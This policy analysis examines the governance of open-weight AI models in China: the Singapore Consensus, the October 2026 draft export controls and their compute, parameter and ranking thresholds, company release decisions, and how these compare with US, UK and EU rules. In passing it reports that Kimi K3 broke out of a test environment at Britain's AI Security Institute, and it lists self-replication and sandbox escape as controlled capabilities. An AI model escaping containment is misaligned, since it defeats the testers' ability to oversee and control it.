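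The Waterloo study is useful to a company choosing a model and to a government deciding what to allow. But it can't restore refusals in copies that people have already altered, and criminals who removed the refusals have no wish to restore them. The European researchers Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel accept in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that outsiders can stress-test open models, but they warn that some dangers may come to light only after major misuse.

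Outsiders also learn little from published weights about what the developer already knew. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, finds that many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal safety tests and have no whistleblower policies. Z.ai published a list of vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had identified, all of which Z.ai said were already public. It later took the list down and said that future findings would appear in state databases. The host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, introducing an interview with Brian Tse of Concordia AI, called Chinese companies much more open than American ones in some important ways, which is fair for weights but much less so for safety records.

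The notes to the Tsinghua discussion describe a "worrying" turn toward closed benchmarks, whose questions outsiders can't see. Some secrecy makes sense because a developer can train a model on public questions and raise its score without making it any better. Giving independent auditors access to the hidden questions would be a reasonable compromise.

Supporters of openness can rightly reply that scrutiny helps against misuse indirectly, because defenders learn from tests of one release what to expect, and developers learn where to set the threshold for the next. This is a reason to study every open-weight model closely after release. But it is a poor reason to publish a dangerous model, because the developer could have let outsiders modify it before release.

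Invited scrutiny is limited because the developer picks the testers and decides how long they get, whereas publication lets in critics it would never have invited. A developer can get most of the benefits of both approaches by bringing in independent testers early and publishing the weights later. But the early tests are useful only if a bad result would stop the release.

### The Singapore Consensus

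*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a joint document by Chinese and foreign experts, covers some of these issues. It followed a meeting in Singapore in May and sets out the most urgent research problems. Casper, Mindermann, and Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI were the lead writers, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. The steering committee included Bengio, Brian Tse, Xue Lan, Zhou Bowen, and Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.

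The document says open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. It says they offer unique benefits for research and customisation, but also links them to many incidents of misuse. Once a developer releases the weights, the risks spread irreversibly across borders, and the safeguards are relatively easy to remove. Casper and Mindermann conclude that countries share an interest in managing misuse of these models.

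They recommend research in several areas:

- testing for the worst misuse before release, including deliberate retraining for harm
- filtering training data, which they consider the hardest safeguard to strip out afterwards
- making models "unlearn" dangerous abilities in a way that lasts
- tracing harmful models and their actions back to their origin
- strengthening society's ability to withstand misuse, because prevention alone will not be enough

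Societal resilience has become more prominent since the 2025 edition. A growing number of incidents led the contributors to treat it as a separate branch of safety research, alongside risk assessment, safer development and control.

The Singapore document is more explicit about the irreversibility of open release than TC260, which states that nobody can update and repair every copy. Several of China's most senior AI scientists helped to steer the Singapore document, which describes the problem much as the International AI Safety Report does. This is good evidence that the description is not peculiar to the West. It also makes it harder to explain disagreements over release by saying that Chinese experts don't understand that it is irreversible.

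It is weaker evidence that the description is correct, because some of its contributors also worked on the other documents. Bengio, Casper and Kwan Yee Ng worked on the International AI Safety Report, and Galeev and Tse worked on the open-weight framework.

Joint authorship also doesn't commit anyone to a policy. The contributors gave their views as individuals, and Casper and Mindermann call the result a scientific consensus on research priorities, "not a policy document". Calling worst-case testing a research priority means that scientists should learn to do it better, which is a much weaker demand than requiring every developer to do it before publishing. Shanghai AI Laboratory's published ratings did not include such tests of deliberate misuse, although Zhou sat on the steering committee.

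The list of contributors also has nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, which publish three of China's best-known families of open-weight models, although it includes people from Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei. But we can infer little about a company's views from its absence. Z.ai, for example, co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues and released GLM-5.3 in stages, much as the cautious experts recommend.

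## What do Chinese authorities and companies do about releasing weights?

The Chinese government encourages developers to publish weights, and it let Moonshot publish even Kimi K3. Its main move toward control is an October 2026 draft revision of the export rules. Under the draft, a developer would need a licence to publish the weights of a top model, but the Commerce Ministry promises to grant it automatically. The ministry also wants to ban the export of some offensive cyber technology. Several companies have themselves weakened or held back models, and their motives are hard to separate.

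### From the AI Plus plan to Xi's speech

Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, traces the official slogan "open source and openness" to a 2017 national AI plan in an article for Tech Policy Press. The slogan originally meant open software development and sharing advances between industries, but it now also refers to open weights.

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, backed open source in its AI Plus plan for spreading AI through the economy. As Cheung and Wang point out, it also promised to help developing countries build up their AI, and published weights are a cheap way to do that. In July 2026, 29 countries signed on as founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new body based in Shanghai. Cheung and Wang see access to models as the main thing the organization offers.

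President Xi Jinping's speech at the same conference set out four "views". The first was openness, and it included the line "We must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". The second was a call to take risks more seriously and keep AI secure and controllable, and Xi closed by asking for better measures against loss of control. Some observers took the line on open source to mean that China had committed itself to open weights whatever the risk. Webster disagrees and concludes that the government wants both openness and control but has not yet decided how to balance them.

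The two aims conflict much more after a model's weights are released than before, because nobody controls the copies after that. A government that wants both can allow most releases and block a few before publication, roughly as several Chinese scholars have proposed.

### Signs of a tiered system, and doubts about a crackdown

Cheung and Wang expect "tiered governance", in which developers could freely release models with basic capabilities, the most advanced models would go through a security review, and the most sensitive would stay in China. They rely partly on a May 2026 roundtable held by a court under the Supreme People's Court, where Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers: a simple filing for ordinary open-source technology, export controls and security assessments for frontier technology, and little or no open release for technology relevant to national security.

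Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models whose weights nobody may publish. The list would include any model that could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. The second criterion is very broad, since any good coding model can find some vulnerabilities.

Professors' proposals are weak evidence of what a government will do, but in July Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models, both open and closed. The sources said the limits might apply only to future models or never come into force, according to *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* in Webster's newsletter, Transpacifica. Officials at the meetings also suggested treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law, according to Cheung and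 Wang. Later that month, a commentary account run by state television explained the tiered approach to a general audience.

Webster was more cautious about predicting limits. Observers had been forecasting a crackdown since DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, and the releases kept coming. He expects officials to step in only when a risk they can't reduce outweighs what China gains in business and reputation, and he doubts that the usual candidates have reached that point:

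- Dissidents could use an uncensored model, but they would still have to get past identity checks and surveillance to reach many people online.
- Foreign states can already spy on and sabotage Chinese networks, so a better hacking model changes a danger that China already faces.
- A demonstration that a model can help make a pathogen might alarm leaders, but they could respond with rules on training data or refusals and leave open release alone.
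- American companies will probably run into new dangers first, which would give Beijing time to block the next Chinese release.

The last two points are weaker than the others. Refusals offer little protection once a model's weights are public, so a rule about biology would have to apply to the training data. And China can learn from American accidents only if its models stay behind American ones and the Americans disclose what happened.

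### What the October draft covers

On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48, which proposes 40 additions to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest biomedicine and solar power. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, counts six prohibited AI technologies and 17 restricted ones.

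The prohibition that matters most for open weights covers AI that writes malicious code and alters it to avoid detection. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), it applies only if the technology meets specified thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Colville adds that the prohibited cyber capabilities include self-replication and escaping from a sandbox (an isolated test environment). Shanghai AI Laboratory also tests for self-replication, but treats it as a sign that people might lose control of a model.

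The ministries also want to prohibit the export of models trained on "core data", the state's most sensitive data category, and of high-performance agents for military or government systems. They would restrict rather than prohibit the export of AI that helps people find software vulnerabilities. Jincheng Tongda & Neal note that such tools can be used for defence as well as attack.

For large models in general, the restricted technology includes the weights, important checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, architecture designs, and methods for training a model or running it faster. A model's technology falls under this entry if the model meets any of three conditions:

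- its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it is among the world's top ten on a recognised measure

Press accounts differ on how these conditions combine. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Bloomberg report, describes restrictions on models that were trained on "important data" and also have either two trillion parameters or a top-ten rank. "Important data" is a category below core data. Under this account, a developer that used none of it could export a model of any size. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists the data and the thresholds separately.

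The wording of the draft supports Shivam. ChinaTalk (2026), which quotes the Chinese text, explains that passing any one of the three thresholds is enough. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal also reads them as alternatives, and treats important data as a separate ground for restriction with its own exceptions. One exception is for models whose training set is no more than 0.1% important data, if they meet further conditions, such as not reproducing that data in their answers. The firm warns that a model that qualifies can still be restricted because of its size or rank.

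### What the thresholds measure

ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, reports that no released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold by 20 October, and that the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. This is partly because chips are scarce and partly because many Chinese models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a small part of the model processes any given piece of text.

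A common rule of thumb shows how much this matters:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens of training text

Going by the usual naming convention, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time. That puts it well above the parameter threshold, but Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations.

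Only four Chinese models since mid-2024 have crossed the two-trillion-parameter threshold: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8. More will follow, since Alibaba has announced plans for models with five to ten trillion parameters. But ChinaTalk notes that a developer could design a model to stay just under the threshold.

The top-ten condition is the vaguest. The draft refers to "mainstream" testing organisations and large industrial platforms, in China and abroad, but does not name any. The rankings can cover overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency. A cheap model could therefore need a licence because it is popular, and another because it is unusually safe. Rankings also change from week to week, so a developer may not know before release whether its model will meet the condition.

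None of the three conditions measures how dangerous a model is. A huge model would need a licence even if its training data had been carefully filtered. A small model trained for hacking might meet none of the conditions, in which case only the separate cyber entries could apply. The conditions also don't require a developer to test its model with the refusals removed, which Tse and colleagues recommend before any release of open weights.

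### Registration and automatic licences

The restrictions were only proposals in October, but a temporary registration system took effect on the day of the announcement. Until the final catalogue is in force, anyone who exports a listed technology must first register the export with the Commerce Ministry, even if the export was already under way. 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) lists what an exporter must state, including the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected price.

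Registration applies to selling a technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, transferring control of its owner to a foreigner, and anything else the ministry specifies. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give model weights as an example of a technology licensed for use abroad. Publishing weights is harder to classify because there is no buyer and no price. But ChinaTalk found that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases.

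DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first companies to get through the process. On 22 October, the state television account that had explained tiered governance in July announced that both had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. The Chinese technology site IT之家 carried the news in *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Two approvals in a week, publicised by state media, show that the government wanted companies to keep publishing, but they are little evidence of how it would treat a model that worried it.

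Under the final rules, technology already made public through an open-source release or an academic paper would be exempt. New open-source releases of restricted technology would get an automatic licence. A ministry spokesperson described the process as 即报即出, meaning roughly that a company can export as soon as it reports, in questions and answers that IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduced.

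It is unclear how automatic this would be. According to Colville, China has no established procedure for automatic licences in technology exports. It has used them for imported goods since 2004, and those usually take ten working days. He thinks the ministries mainly want to monitor releases, but that they could later use the same procedure to delay or block one. The automatic licence also applies only to the restricted category, so a developer could not use it to publish something on the prohibited list.

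The consultation closed on 15 November. On 17 November, Ding and Anderson still described the rules as a draft, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warned companies not to treat the promised exemptions as already in force. Registration is therefore the only part of the announcement that companies must follow now. Separately, the economic planning agency said in early November that it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers.

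### Three models under the draft

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it crosses the parameter threshold whatever data Moonshot used. But Moonshot uploaded the full weights in July, and the draft exempts public technology, so anyone abroad can keep downloading them without a licence. Moonshot would still need a licence to sell a foreign company anything it kept private, such as its training code and unpublished checkpoints.

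No DeepSeek model, including V4-Pro, has more than two trillion parameters or has reached the computing threshold, so only the top-ten condition could apply. That is a real possibility because usage counts, and Colville reports that a related model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, ranked first on OpenRouter for usage. As with K3, the published weights would remain exempt, so the condition would matter only for DeepSeek's unpublished technology.

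Now suppose that Moonshot trains a successor to K3 with three trillion parameters and hasn't released it yet. What it needs depends on how it wants to reach foreign users:

| Moonshot's plan | Under the interim rules | If the draft becomes final |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights for anyone to download | Register, as DeepSeek and MiniMax did | Automatic licence |
| Sell access through an app or API | Apparently nothing | Nothing |
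| Run the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Register if it licenses the technology to a foreign entity | Automatic licence |
| Install the model on a foreign bank's servers | Register | Ordinary licence |
| Export it with cyber abilities on the prohibited list | Register | Not allowed |

The fourth row leads to the odd result that Moonshot would need an ordinary licence to give the weights to one bank but only an automatic licence to publish them for everyone. Once published, the weights would be public technology, and the bank could download them without a licence.

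Only the rule in the last row could stop an open release. It is unclear when a general-purpose model would count as prohibited cyber technology rather than as a coding model that some people misuse. Jincheng Tongda & Neal think an important factor may be whether a system is specifically or mainly intended for sensitive uses, which would leave most coding models allowed. But if high scores on a hacking test were enough to prohibit a model, K3's successor might be prohibited. Ding and Anderson report that K3 itself broke out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, though it did not try to attack other companies' websites.

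### What the draft suggests about official beliefs

The ministry's stated reason is the risk of misuse. Its spokesperson warned that malicious groups could use AI-generated malware against infrastructure, defence and core government systems, and said that AI must remain under human control. The ban on exporting such technology fits this explanation.

Many of the other rules protect intellectual property. The AI entries also cover chip design, large computing clusters and translation systems for languages spoken in China. Registration is required when a Chinese company comes under foreign control, whether or not its product is dangerous. ChinaTalk links this requirement to Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to be bought by Meta. Chinese authorities then had the purchase reversed. Xi said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property bears on national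 security.

Analysts also see the controls as a source of bargaining power. In recent years China has used the same catalogue to control technologies that other countries depend on, such as rare-earth processing. In 2020 it added algorithms after President Trump threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business. In the Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, Ryan Etzcorn of Ankura China Advisors says the new draft targets industries where China has a growing advantage. Charles Li of TeamT5 thinks Beijing increasingly regards its models' cyber skills as strategic assets.

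Officials probably think the benefits of open release still outweigh the risks for most frontier models. The best clue is that the draft gives open source automatic licences. Officials who mainly feared irreversible misuse would be stricter about publishing weights than about selling them to one customer, and those who cared only about intellectual property would also restrict publication, since it gives the weights away. An engineer at Z.ai gave Cheung and Wang one reason to favour openness, which is that few people have the computers to run the largest models at a dangerous scale, and the United States, which does, already has better models. This is more reassuring about rival states than about criminals, who can rent servers or use smaller models.

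The ministry also seems to take cyberattacks more seriously than AI-assisted biological weapons, at least in this draft. None of the AI entries that Colville lists concerns biology. The biomedical part would ban the export of certain techniques for modifying pathogens, according to National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026), but such a ban is different from controlling a model that could help someone learn those techniques. Huang's proposed list would have covered such a model. Officials may be planning to deal with the danger through safety standards, so the gap doesn't prove that they think it is small.

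### What companies do, and why

The companies had commercial reasons to publish weights. Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but began publishing weights after DeepSeek released R1. Its product director, Li Zixuan, said that openness brings fame and then paying API customers, and that American customers would not trust a Chinese company's API without that openness. Webster adds that start-ups short of chips can't serve every user themselves, so they lose less business when others host their models.

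Alibaba is in a different position because it has a large cloud business. It offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, which Webster thinks it did for commercial reasons. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of a dispute inside the company in January 2026, in which engineers wanted to publish the weights in full and managers cared more about API revenue. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba published the weights of its "Max" models again, but asked for a share of revenue from other companies that host them.

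In November, Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen. Ding and Anderson describe this as part of a wider shift after the export proposal, but they don't report Alibaba's reason. The proposal alone is a poor explanation, because a restricted model would have received an automatic licence. Alibaba may have doubted that it would get the licence, or the model's cyber capabilities may have been close to the prohibited level. A commercial motive is at least as likely, since Alibaba had withheld a flagship before there was any such proposal.

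Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 looks more like a safety measure. The company published the weights in August, two months before the export proposal, so it was not complying with the draft. But Z.ai had attended the ministry's meetings in July and knew that officials were considering limits, so it may have staged the release partly to show that the industry could manage the risk itself.

Moonshot and Tencent reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Hy4. The draft gave them a direct incentive to do so, because a model with prohibited cyber skills could not be exported, while a weaker one could be exported with an automatic licence. The timing suggests that Moonshot also had another reason. Concordia AI (2026) mentioned Kimi's curbs on cyber offence in a newsletter of 29 October, 13 days after the announcement. If Moonshot made the change by filtering its training data, it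 probably started before the draft came out. By then, the British and American tests of K3 had already given Moonshot a safety reason to act.

Moonshot and Tencent had safety, commercial and regulatory reasons to do the same thing, so their decisions don't show which reason mattered most. How they handle hazardous biological knowledge would be better evidence, since the reported AI entries give them no reason to remove it. A model they offered only inside China would also be better evidence, because export rules wouldn't apply to it.

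Li Xiaojian, the entrepreneur from the Tsinghua podcast, runs the safety company Fangcun AI. He told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive cyber material from training balances cost and effectiveness well, but that no current method eliminates the risk completely.

Webster suggested two signs that the government was limiting open weights: companies that used to publish their best models would stop, or open models would come with restrictions that officials required. Alibaba's decision resembles the first, and the weakened models from Moonshot and Tencent resemble the second. But nobody has shown that the government ordered any of these changes.

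### The United States, Britain and the European Union

The International AI Safety Report does not state Western policy, and Western governments have no common policy on open weights. The United States currently has no legal tool to control published weights, according to Cheung and Wang. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required export licences for the weights of advanced closed models, but not for published weights. It used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the Chinese draft. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect.

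American officials have since intervened over closed models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign parties from using two AI models, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from Shenzhen. By early July it had withdrawn an export-control order on Anthropic's main models. Washington's debate about open weights has mostly concerned Chinese models, and proposals in July would ban models by country of origin or label them. The leading American developers keep their best models closed, so, as Webster notes, nobody has seen whether the US government would stop them from publishing the weights.

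In Britain, the AI Security Institute has given the clearest official warning about open weights, but it is a testing body and can't block a release.

The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, exempts developers of open-source models from some documentation duties unless the model poses "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the proposed Chinese threshold. The largest Chinese models took about 2 × 10²⁵, which is above the European threshold but below the Chinese one. A developer that puts such a model on the European market must evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, and reduce the risks it finds, even if the weights are free to download. The Chinese draft controls whether a model may leave the country but doesn't require the developer to test it first.
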